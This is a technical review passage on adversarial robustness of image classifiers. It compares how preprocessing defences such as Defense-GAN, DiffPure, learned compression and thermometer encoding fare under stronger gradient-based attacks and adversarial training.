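The real Defense-GAN is an imperfect projector. It takes a limited number of gradient steps from several random codes, and often ends at a code whose picture is similar but not identical to the input. When Athalye and colleagues passed their adversarial pictures through it, this small error changed the pictures enough that the attack failed.

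A two-pixel example shows how an imperfect search can protect an input. Let G(z) = (z, z), and let f label an image "light" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The input is (0.45, 0.45), and each pixel may change by up to 0.08. The attacker submits G(0.52) = (0.52, 0.52). A perfect search would return it unchanged, and f would label it "light". If the real search starts at z = 0 and stops after covering 95% of the distance, it returns (0.494, 0.494), which f correctly labels "dark". An attacker who knows about this shortfall can submit (0.53, 0.53) instead, and the search then returns (0.5035, 0.5035), which f labels "light". Correcting for the shortfall is harder against Defense-GAN, because its random starts make the error difficult to predict.

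Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real projector with BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. The successful attacks used distortions of up to 0.0051 (a Euclidean distance of about 4.0), about 2.7 times the average needed against the undefended classifier (about 1.45).

The 55% is an upper bound on Defense-GAN's robustness from one fairly crude attack, since the identity function poorly approximates a search that ends at a slightly different point each time. The result also doesn't support the theory behind Defense-GAN, because an exact projection would have done worse.

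### How DiffPure adds and removes noise

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Nie and colleagues turned one into a purifier, DiffPure, by adding only some of the noise to an existing image and then removing it. The first stage is a single formula:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t\* rises from 0 to 1. At each step of the second stage, a neural network estimates which direction leads to a more probable image. The purifier moves the image slightly in that direction, adds a small amount of fresh noise and repeats until it reaches time zero. A standard classifier then labels the result.

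Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and adversarial images steadily closer. They also prove an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original, and part of that bound grows with t\*, which sets the amount of noise. The noise must be strong enough to remove the perturbation without destroying the content of the picture. On CIFAR-10, they use t\* = 0.1 for the main test.

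With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models generally scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. The noise is therefore about five times as large as the maximum change to any one value, which seems enough to mask it.

But the perturbation is a pattern across 3,072 values. If every value changes by the full budget, someone who knows the pattern can multiply each noisy value by the sign of its change and add up the results. The perturbation contributes about 182 to the total, while the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 18. The pattern is still easy to detect, so the purifier depends on the denoising network to discard it. The theorem shows that the distributions get closer, but not that they are close at t\* = 0.1.

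In the first evaluation of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. A WideResNet-28-10 with DiffPure in front of it had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was about five points higher than that of the best adversarially trained network of the same type without extra training data. On ImageNet, at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure had 40.93% robust accuracy.

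### Getting a gradient through the denoising

Backpropagating through the denoising normally requires storing all of the network's intermediate results at every step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Nie and colleagues kept memory use constant with the adjoint method. It treats the denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation in the opposite direction, reconstructing the intermediate images and accumulating the gradient along the way. In theory the gradient is exact, but the solver's finite steps introduce numerical errors.

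Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that errors in the adjoint method's gradients had weakened the attack on DiffPure. They replaced the long denoising process with a surrogate that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can backpropagate directly through the surrogate, then test the resulting image on the full defence. They ran 200 steps of PGD with 20 draws per step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DiffPure kept 74.38% accuracy against the supposedly exact adjoint gradients, but only 46.84% against gradients from the surrogate, even though the surrogate only approximates the defence.

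*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computes gradients through the full purification process. It runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image at each step. It then works backwards, rerunning each step to recover the internal results, computing that step's gradient, and freeing the memory before moving to the next. This is a form of gradient checkpointing, which uses extra computation to save memory. An earlier program that stored everything could not reach 30 diffusion steps, while this one handled 1,000.

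Kang and colleagues also added a second loss term that pushes the image at each denoising stage away from the noisy image at the same stage. This gives the attack a signal from the middle of the loop as well as from the classifier at the end. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.64% to 46.88% with the same classifier and budget. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, it fell from 40.93% to 28.13%.

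They attributed much of the earlier robustness to vanishing or exploding gradients, but Lee and Kim had reached almost the same figure on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary loss. *ADBM* (2024), which used full gradients and many draws without the extra term, measured 45.83% for a version with 100 denoising steps. The gradient through DiffPure seems to have been usable all along, but the first evaluation had not computed it accurately.

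The measured accuracy also depended on the attack. Lee and Kim measured 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 17 points higher than under PGD with the same kind of gradients. AutoAttack had also been weak against random transformations.

### How much the randomness contributes

Nie and colleagues also tested a version that removes the noise deterministically. It used the same network and had slightly higher clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy was only 39.86%, so the fresh noise added during denoising seemed to raise robust accuracy by about 31 points. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that randomness is the main source of protection. It considers an attacker who is stronger than the usual white-box one because they also know the random numbers. It concludes that diffusion purifiers are largely unable to remove perturbations and protect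 mainly by stopping the attacker from finding an effective direction.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) maps how purifiers respond to small changes and finds that purification rarely restores the response to the clean image. More often, it smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

The 31-point benefit that Nie and colleagues saw from random denoising shrinks under better attacks. Lee and Kim compared the standard random denoiser with DDIM, a sampler that usually adds no fresh noise. With 100 noising steps, the random denoiser kept 44.77% accuracy under attack and DDIM kept 37.15%. With 200, they kept 50.43% and 51.29%. *ADBM* found a gap of less than five points with 100 denoising steps and none with ten. Both samplers start from a randomly noised image, so these tests don't measure the value of all the randomness. But most of the benefit in Nie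 and colleagues' results may have come from the adjoint method's poor gradients.

### What BPDA missed

Before these re-evaluations, BPDA was the usual white-box test for purifiers. Lee and Kim compared it with the best attack they could run using the defence's own gradients. They tested four defences, all on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Defence | How it cleans the image | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy under direct gradients |
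|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Repeated noisy steps towards more probable images | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DiffPure | Adds noise and removes it | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | Same, while pulling the result towards the input | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO | Predicts a clean colour for each pixel | 47.18% | 0.00% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives a plausible reason for the results on diffusion models. Even on clean images, a diffusion purifier makes larger, more structured changes than blurring or JPEG compression, so BPDA's identity approximation no longer matches what the purifier does. PixelDefend was an easier target for BPDA because it had to stay close to its input.

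BPDA could not rank different versions of the same purifier by robustness. GDMP uses guidance, which adjusts each denoising step to keep the output similar to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two kinds of guidance, and all three versions kept about 75% accuracy under BPDA. Under direct gradients, accuracy was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with the standard guidance, and 6.88% with guidance based on a different measure of similarity. Guidance preserves the picture's content, but it can also preserve the perturbation, which is part of the input. The version with 6.88% accuracy preserved the input best and had the highest accuracy on clean images, 93.75%.

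Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, which passes a classifier's internal features through a differential equation designed to pull them back to stable points. Its designers, like DiffPure's, had used the adjoint method to compute gradients. AutoAttack left 57.76% accuracy with adjoint gradients and 49.28% with direct ones. The underlying classifier had 53.69% without SODEF, so SODEF lowered accuracy by about four points, although the adjoint gradients had made it appear to raise accuracy by about the same amount.

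Croce and colleagues similarly found that the hedge defence and the anti-adversary did not improve on their underlying classifiers. Optimising at test time makes a defence harder to evaluate but does not by itself make it more robust.

### Faults in the gradient code

An attacker with enough memory for exact gradients can still compute them incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several faults in existing programs for attacking diffusion purifiers. In some, a rounding error could make the backward pass call the denoising network at slightly different timesteps from the forward pass. Others processed draws one after another, so they averaged too few.

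The most serious fault concerned guidance, which is usually the gradient of a similarity measure. An attacker therefore has to differentiate a gradient, which standard software does not do by default. Without this step, the attacker loses part of the gradient in GDMP and all of it in MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. MimicDiffusion's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives and measured 25.78%, even when the system purified each image 128 times and took a majority vote.

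This gradient shattering is accidental, because MimicDiffusion has a useful gradient that only the software's default settings hid. A researcher checking the attack code for errors would have found nothing that looked wrong, since the program runs normally and returns a number.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical account of why exact gradients work. They describe the attack as adjusting the parameters of the denoising network, which is confusing because the weights never change. More usefully, they point out that the denoiser is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. With an accurate gradient, an attacker can find inputs that the purifier turns into misclassified images, so the original perturbation doesn't have to survive purification.

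Correct code had less effect on DiffPure than on MimicDiffusion. In the new tests, DiffPure kept 48.05% accuracy when each finished adversarial image was purified once. That is well below the 62.11% that *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* had reported, but no lower than the results of Lee and Kim or Kang and colleagues. However, Kassis and colleagues used only ten attack steps, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's test.

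### One purification or many

The larger differences in later papers come from how they count an error. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that testing one purification per image understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. They counted an image as broken if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. Kassis and colleagues used this rule with ten purifications, and also tested a majority vote over the ten.

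| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Gradient through DiffPure | An image counts as broken if | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One purification fails | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter surrogate | One purification fails | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | Checkpointing, extra loss | One purification fails | 46.88% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | Any of ten fails | 17.19% |
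| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected checkpointing | The majority vote of ten is wrong | 39.45% |

The last two rows use a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, and 256 images, so differences of a few points between papers mean little.

The attack behind the 17.19% figure checks ten purifications at every step and stops at the first error. An attack of 100 steps can therefore draw up to 1,000 purifications of an image as it changes, so even rare chance errors are likely to count. The figure is appropriate for an attacker with unlimited attempts, but an attacker with only ten attempts at a live system would do worse, because that system draws new noise each time. The majority-vote figure depends less on isolated errors and is more useful to a defender, who can choose to purify each image ten times.

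Wang and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients over draws misleads the attacker, because only some random purifications of an image are vulnerable. They proposed following only the gradients from those. In their own implementation, this selective attack left 22.66% accuracy under the any-of-ten rule, compared with 36.91% for ordinary averaging. Kassis and colleagues repeated both attacks with corrected gradients and judged them by majority vote. The selective attack beat averaging by three images out of 256 against DiffPure, but did worse against GDMP, where it left 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for averaging.

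They ran the same comparison for Kang and colleagues' extra loss. The loss made no difference against DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and weakened the attack on one ImageNet classifier, where accuracy under attack was 42.21% with the loss and 32.81% without it. When the gradients are computed correctly, plain averaging seems to work at least as well as methods designed for diffusion models.

### Smooth perturbations

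Under the usual perturbation budget, a majority vote over DiffPure's outputs still gets a substantial share of images right. Kassis and colleagues reduced that share to almost zero by changing the kind of perturbation. Ordinary PGD changes each pixel separately, which produces a grainy pattern that DiffPure's noise can partly mask. Their low-frequency attack passes the changes through a chain of learned smoothing filters, so that neighbouring pixels change together. It limits the LPIPS distance between the original and altered images to 0.05, rather than limiting the largest change to a pixel. LPIPS uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look.

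Under attack, DiffPure kept 2.73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, using a majority vote over 128 purifications per image. On ImageNet, with eight purifications, its accuracy fell to 0% on all three classifiers. *TARO* (2026) ran the same type of attack on CIFAR-10 and measured 0.0% accuracy for both a DiffPure variant and a purifier that removes the noise in one step. The paper proposes a different diffusion purifier and reports that it is substantially more robust to this attack.

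The attacker could change individual pixels by more than 8/255, so these results do not mean that DiffPure has 0% accuracy at that limit. But they weaken Nie and colleagues' argument that purification should handle unfamiliar attacks, because adding independent noise to every pixel works much better against some perturbations than others.

Lee and Kim proposed their own, stronger diffusion purifier, which purifies each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combines ten such runs. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 55.82%, nine points higher than DiffPure's but about ten points lower than that of the best adversarially trained network of the same type under PGD. *Keep It Real* points out that Lee and Kim tested the purifier only with the attack that had broken older ones, and did not design an attack for it.

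*Keep It Real* then attacked a weakened version with nine diffusion steps on ImageNet, at 8/255. Accuracy fell to about 20%, estimated from only 64 images. The attack took two days on two high-end graphics cards, or 16 images per card per day. At that speed, few groups can test a purifier thoroughly, and a high reported accuracy may only mean that nobody has yet run a long attack.

### Compression that produces realistic images

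Learned compression is a much faster way to reconstruct an image. One network encodes the image in a small amount of data, and a second network decodes it. Some compressors are trained only to stay close to the original, which tends to blur the result. Others are also trained for realism, and fill in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where the original detail was lost. *Keep It Real* compared the two kinds on ImageNet as defences for a ResNet-50 classifier.

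Hyperprior, which aims only for closeness to the input, shows the clearest gradient masking. It kept 78.92% accuracy under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 79.20%. When the researchers replaced its gradient with random numbers, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradient helped the attack little more than noise did. When they instead used gradients from a separate network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

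CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable level of realism, behaved differently. At the high-realism setting, substituted gradients did fairly little damage, and at 4/255 the most effective attacks used gradients through CRDR itself. *Keep It Real* takes this as evidence that CRDR does not simply mask its gradients. But the paper's main comparison used only ten PGD steps, and longer attacks were far more successful.

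| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 8/255 | High realism, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 8.56% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 3.12% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 2.42% | 8.86% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 1.70% | 7.46% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 1.52% | 6.46% |

Clean accuracy was 46.14% at the low setting and 62.02% at the high one. The high setting did better in every test, even allowing for its higher clean accuracy, so the experiments support the claim that realism makes CRDR harder to attack. They don't show that CRDR is robust, because it lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy at 4/255 and about nine-tenths at 8/255, and accuracy was still falling slowly after 400 steps. *Keep It Real* also describes CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers, but that comparison relies on a ten-step result of 35.88%.

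Realism alone did not make the defence robust either. With HiFiC, a realistic counterpart to Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 11.83% at 4/255 after only ten steps of PGD. HiFiC did better than Hyperprior under the best attack on each, but attackers could easily use its gradients.

CRDR also causes some gradient masking. The loss around an attacked image was about six times as uneven with CRDR as with the bare classifier, at both settings. When the defence applied CRDR several times in a row, the best attack differentiated through fewer rounds than the defence used. Repeated JPEG compression showed the same effect more strongly. Against 50 rounds of compression, an attack that differentiated through all 50 left 67.92% accuracy at 8/255, while one that differentiated through a single round left 7.10%.

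*Keep It Real* suggests that perfectly realistic reconstruction would be an ideal defence because every output would look like a natural image. The attack on Defense-GAN's ideal projector casts doubt on this because the generator could produce images that the classifier mislabelled. A reconstruction can also look realistic but show something different from the original image. *Keep It Real* left out the most realistic compressors, which use diffusion models, because attacking them at scale would have taken too much computation.

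## Why adversarial training adds little to preprocessing

Combining adversarial training with preprocessing has mostly given disappointing results. The two can be combined because adversarial training changes the classifier and preprocessing changes its input, and the papers that introduced thermometer encoding, the five input transformations and PixelDefend all proposed doing so. But adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. Preprocessing that hides the gradient or fills it with noise weakens this attack, so the network learns from examples that are too easy.

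Adversarial training can make a preprocessing defence look better even when the preprocessing lowers robustness. For example, if adversarial training raises a defence's robust accuracy from 0% to 30% but gives the same classifier 47% without preprocessing, the defender would do better to remove the preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues compared an adversarially trained classifier with and without PixelDefend and found that PixelDefend added no robustness.

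Qiu, Zeng and colleagues write in *An Effective and Efficient Preprocessing-based Approach to Mitigate Advanced Adversarial Attacks* that most earlier preprocessing defences lack robustness even when combined with adversarial training. But the figures they list for PixelDefend and the input transformations come from Athalye and colleagues, who measured them without adversarial training. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments that train a model with both defences and then attack it.

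### Thermometer encoding and its own attack

Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to make networks less linear, so that many tiny changes to an input would no longer add up. Their method replaces each colour value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of l ones and zeros:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l$$

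Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and higher values have more ones. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move 0.66 only between 0.629 and 0.691, which isn't enough to cross a level and change the code. From 0.68, the same attacker can reach 0.711 and change the seventh digit from 0 to 1.

Like rounding, the code has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD can't supply examples for adversarial training. Buckman et al. therefore designed their own attack, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent (LS-PGA). For each colour value, it keeps a score for every level within the budget. The network receives a score-weighted blend of the levels' codes, and gradient ascent adjusts the scores to raise the loss. Training against seven steps of LS-PGA appeared to work extremely well. Buckman et al. reported 79.16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10,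 compared with a previous best of 50.00%.

Athalye and colleagues attacked the same design using BPDA, with this smooth stand-in:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\; 0),\; 1\big)$$

For x = 0.68, the stand-in gives 0.58, 0.48, 0.38, 0.28, 0.18, 0.08 and then four zeros. Rounding every positive entry up to 1 recovers the real code. (Their paper has a "floor" function here, which rounds down and would turn all ten entries into zeros, so this is probably a slip.) The stand-in has a slope of 1 at the six entries that are on and 0 at the others. The attacker's gradient for the colour value is therefore the sum of the network's gradients over the entries that are on:

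$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} \;\approx\; \sum_{k\,:\,k/l \,<\, x} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \tau_k}$$

This is a crude guide, because the only entry that an attacker starting from 0.68 can change is the seventh, which contributes nothing to the sum. The attack still works, perhaps because a trained network tends to respond similarly to neighbouring entries.

| CIFAR-10, budget 0.031 | Accuracy under LS-PGA | Accuracy under BPDA |
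|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

An adversarially trained network without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in Athalye and colleagues' main results and about 50% in their graph of accuracy against perturbation size. Adding the encoding therefore lowered accuracy by 17 to 20 percentage points.

LS-PGA was a poor attack to train against. On an encoded network without adversarial training, it left half the accuracy, while BPDA left 1% at about half the budget. This is probably partly because LS-PGA searches with blended codes, which the network never receives from a real image. Training made the network resist the examples that LS-PGA finds, but many stronger ones remained. Some were easy to find. Examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the accuracy of the 80% model to 67%.

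Training the encoded network against BPDA would directly test this explanation. Athalye and colleagues did not report that experiment, so the encoding might do no harm if the inner attack were strong enough. There would still be little reason to use it, because the encoding by itself gave no measurable improvement over a standard network.

### Denoisers that weaken a robust classifier

A learned denoiser has usable gradients, so it need not weaken the inner attack. The trouble with most denoisers is that their training examples target the wrong system. Their designers usually take a finished classifier f, make adversarial examples against it, and train the denoiser g to clean them. The attack used for training is

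$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The left-hand problem doesn't involve g, so its solutions stay the same when g changes during training. Solutions to the right-hand problem go out of date every time g changes, as adversarial examples do in ordinary adversarial training.

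Cascade adversarial training, one of the nine 2018 defences, shows how much stale examples can reduce accuracy under attack, even without preprocessing. It makes examples with an iterative attack on one network, adds them to the training set of a second, and uses only one-step attacks on the second network. Athalye and colleagues found that its accuracy was about 16% for a budget of 0.015. Standard adversarial training keeps more than 70% at that budget. The one-step attacks probably contribute to the gap along with the stale examples.

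In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested three denoisers of this kind in front of an adversarially trained classifier. APE-G comes from a generative adversarial network, HGD is the guided denoiser that Athalye and Carlini broke in 2018, and NRP learns by self-supervision. They attacked the denoiser and classifier together, using 40-step PGD at 8/255. MMA and MART, in the table below, are variants of adversarial training.

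| In front of the CIFAR-10 classifier | Standard adversarial training | MMA | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.29% | 43.56% | 48.54% |
| APE-G | 27.35% | 29.02% | 34.34% |
| HGD | 7.86% | 9.09% | 10.97% |
| NRP | 13.71% | 16.56% | 21.32% |
| Denoiser from joint training | 41.65% | 41.73% | 46.75% |
| Denoiser trained alongside a classifier | 43.89% | 42.82% | 48.29% |

All three existing denoisers made the classifiers much less robust, which Zhou and colleagues call the robustness degradation effect. This loss did not show in clean accuracy, which with standard adversarial training was 82.38% without a denoiser and between 82.43% and 82.64% with one.

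The drop in accuracy was just as clear when the denoisers were paired with the classifier they had been trained to protect, so a mismatch between the two doesn't explain it. Under AutoAttack, that classifier, which was trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, kept 44.10% accuracy alone and between 16.35% and 18.51% behind the three denoisers.

A better explanation is that the attacker uses the denoiser, an ordinary network with no robustness of its own, to amplify the changes to the image. Zhou and colleagues found that attacked images lay an average distance of 7.51 from their clean originals before denoising and 18.68 after it. The first figure is consistent with an average change per colour value on the 0–255 scale, where the limit is 8. An adversarially trained classifier has learned to withstand changes of up to 8/255, but here it receives changes about two and a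 half times as large as the attacker's, and its training offers no protection at that distance.

Zhou and colleagues first retrained APE-G and HGD with the same loss functions but on examples made against the combined system. Robustness improved considerably but stayed below that of the bare classifier. They then designed a method called joint adversarial training, which repeats these steps:

1. Search within the budget for a change that moves the combined system's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean image.
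2. Denoise the result and measure how far it is from the clean image, pixel by pixel.
3. Pass it to the classifier and add a loss for a wrong label and for internal features that differ from the clean ones.
4. Update the denoiser to reduce the total.

Despite the name, the classifier stays fixed throughout. When Zhou and colleagues removed either part of the loss in step 3, robustness dropped sharply, so training the denoiser only to restore pixels was not enough.

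Joint training removed nearly all of the damage but produced no benefit. The new denoiser left each classifier in the table between 1.6 and 1.9 points less robust than it was alone. Under AutoAttack, the TRADES classifier's accuracy was 43.25% with the denoiser and 44.10% without it. In a variant, Zhou and colleagues updated a classifier and denoiser together, then moved the denoiser to the three classifiers in the table. Their robustness changed by +0.6, −0.7 and −0.3 points relative to having no denoiser.

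A result like this is unsurprising, since a differentiable denoiser only adds layers to the classifier. Adversarial training can make the longer network robust, but the denoiser brings no special protection, and the classifier could have learned anything the denoiser learns from properly made adversarial examples. The only clear gain was in clean accuracy, which rose from 82.38% to 83.65% with standard adversarial training.

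### The cost of strong examples for random defences

With random preprocessing, a defender who has exact gradients and the right target may still not have enough compute to run the attack during training. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, where they used their own improved attack to adversarially train the classifier behind their tuned random defence.

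That attack needs more than 1,000 steps to reach full strength, whereas on an ordinary network ten PGD steps are nearly as effective as the strongest known attack. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps during training, though that is five times the usual number.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.04% | 6.34% | 81.12% | 29.91% |
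| Same, with adversarial training | 88.83% | 8.68% | 80.69% | 41.30% |
| Standard adversarial training alone | 78.25% | 37.10% | 81.90% | 45.30% |
| TRADES alone | 87.43% | 33.19% | 81.26% | 46.89% |

Only the CIFAR-10 results fit the abstract's description of "a large robustness gain". On Imagenette, the gain was 2.3 points, which the paper calls virtually no improvement. Even on CIFAR-10, the combined system did worse than either form of adversarial training without the transformations.

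The difference between the datasets supports the idea that adversarial training adds little when its inner attack is weak. On CIFAR-10, the standard EOT attack had been almost as good as the improved one, so the problem was fairly easy and 50 steps probably got close to the worst case. On Imagenette, standard EOT had been far weaker. A short attack stops a long way from the worst case there, so a network trained on its results learns little about the examples it will face later. The budgets also differed, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette, so the comparison isn't well controlled.

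Sitawarin and colleagues think training against a 1,000-step attack might in theory produce a robust model on Imagenette, but testing this took more computation than they could manage. If each step averages ten random draws, such an attack needs 10,000 gradient computations per image, a thousand times as many as ten-step PGD. The defender would have to run the attack on every image in every pass through the training set, whereas an attacker runs it once per image.

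Better attacks could require less computation, and random defences might then gain more from adversarial training. But Gao and colleagues found that training on transformed images also makes a classifier more invariant to the transformations, which removes some of the protection.

### Training the purifier on one-step attacks

The main contrary evidence comes from researchers who adversarially train a generative purifier and leave an ordinary classifier unchanged behind it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, start from a model that fills in missing parts of pictures. Their system damages the image at random, has the model restore it, and classifies the result. They considered three kinds of damage:

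- masking random patches;
- adding Gaussian noise and then masking patches;
- adding noise and using four masks in turn, so that the model regenerates every pixel.

They then fine-tune the purifier g on adversarial examples x′, using the loss

$$L = L_{\text{restore}}(x') + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(g(t(x'))),\, y\big)$$

Here t is the random damage, f is the fixed classifier and λ is 0.1. The first term preserves the purifier's ability to produce good pictures. The second penalises the purifier when the classifier misclassifies the restored picture, so training the purifier accounts for the classifier's weaknesses as well as image quality.

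Lin and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using AutoAttack with EOT. With noise and masking, fine-tuning raised it from 59.57% to 72.85% for a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, and it was 76.37% with a larger classifier. The adversarially trained classifiers they compared against reached at most 66.60%.

There are two reasons to doubt these figures. AutoAttack is a poor test of randomised defences, as the results for random transformations and DiffPure showed. Lin and colleagues also made their training examples with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, and a network can learn to make such attacks fail without becoming robust.

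Fine-tuning also seems to have helped much more against one-step attacks than stronger ones when the purifier used the simplest kind of damage, masking alone. In tests that treated the purifier as the identity function, fine-tuning raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 16.60% to 91.99%, close to the clean accuracy of 93.36%. Under 20-step PGD, accuracy rose from zero to only 36.72%.

Lin and colleagues also ran PGD with EOT, using a Euclidean budget of 1.0 and a smaller classifier. These are the results for 20 steps, before and after fine-tuning.

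| Random damage | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 93.36% → 93.36% | 15.04% → 22.46% |
| Noise and masking | 84.18% → 90.04% | 63.09% → 68.75% |
| Noise and four masks | 75.98% → 80.02% | 26.17% → 41.60% |

Adversarial fine-tuning helped all three versions of the purifier. But in the middle row, the version used for the headline results, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points and robust accuracy by 5.7. About 75% of the correctly classified images stayed correct under attack before fine-tuning and 76% afterwards, so most of the gain seems to come from better restoration of damaged images. The other two versions show a clearer gain in robustness but end at a much lower level. The attack also ran for only 20 steps, which is short for a randomised defence.

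Lin and colleagues also placed the purifier in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robust accuracy was higher than with a classifier that hadn't been adversarially trained, but clean accuracy was somewhat lower. This was one of their smaller tests, and it doesn't show how well the combination would withstand a long attack through the purifier.

They chose one-step examples and an older type of generative model partly to save computing time. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with their purifier and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

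### Adversarially trained diffusion models

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, by Liu and colleagues, introduces Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which trains diffusion purifiers with less compute by avoiding the full denoising loop for each training example. ADDT adds noise to a training image, uses the diffusion model to estimate the clean image in a single step, and passes the estimate to a classifier. It then refines a perturbation over five rounds to raise the classifier's error, and trains the diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation.

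Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, and the values in an adversarial perturbation are distributed quite differently. ADDT therefore keeps only the order of the perturbation's values. It draws the same number of Gaussian random values and puts the lowest where the perturbation was lowest, the next lowest where it was next lowest, and so on. For example, a perturbation of (0.03, −0.03, 0.01) and random values of −1.2, 0.1 and 0.8 give (0.8, −1.2, 0.1). Training on the raw perturbations instead made the model's generated images noticeably worse.

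| Purifier, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20 steps, 10 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 55.96% | 48.93% |
| DiffPure with ADDT | 62.11% | 55.76% |
| Smaller model, random denoising | 47.27% | 41.02% |
| Same, with ADDT | 51.46% | 46.19% |
| Smaller model, deterministic denoising | 43.16% | 36.23% |
| Same, with ADDT | 47.85% | 41.11% |

All the attacks used PGD with EOT, which is a better test than AutoAttack. ADDT improved all three purifiers by four to seven points, and the gains held under the longer attack. These results are the best evidence that adversarial training can help preprocessing.

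Liu and colleagues also checked whether the extra training alone explained the gain. Fine-tuning the smaller random purifier on clean images left its accuracy under attack at 47.27%. Fine-tuning it on images perturbed to spoil the reconstruction, without regard to the classifier, gave 46.97%. Accuracy rose, to 51.46%, only when the perturbations targeted the classifier. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a denoiser's training must account for the classifier's mistakes.

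Another test gave the attacker every random number in advance, to separate the removal of perturbations from the effects of randomness. The smaller random purifier's accuracy fell from 47.27% to 16.80%. ADDT raised accuracy in this setting too, so it seems to have made the purifier better at removing perturbations, not just harder to attack.

On larger images, the benefit almost disappeared. Liu and colleagues tested 1,024 ImageNet images at 4/255. Under the longer attack, ADDT raised accuracy from 35.31% to 35.83%, a difference of about five images. They suggest that the method needs a larger diffusion model and more data, as adversarial training of classifiers does. They may be right, but testing this would take a lot of computing, because this evaluation alone took about a week on eight graphics cards.

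A more recent approach leaves the diffusion model alone and trains a second model to recognise what attacks look like. *TARO* describes AAOpt, a 2025 method that searches for the clean image x most likely to explain the received image x_adv:

$$\min_x\; -\log p(x_{\text{adv}} \mid x) \;+\; \lambda R(x)$$

R comes from a diffusion model and is large for improbable images. The first term measures how plausibly an attack could have turned x into the received image. AAOpt learns this term from generated adversarial examples, while simpler methods use the distance between the two images. *TARO* reports that adding the learned term to its own purifier improves robustness under attacks that differentiate through the whole search.

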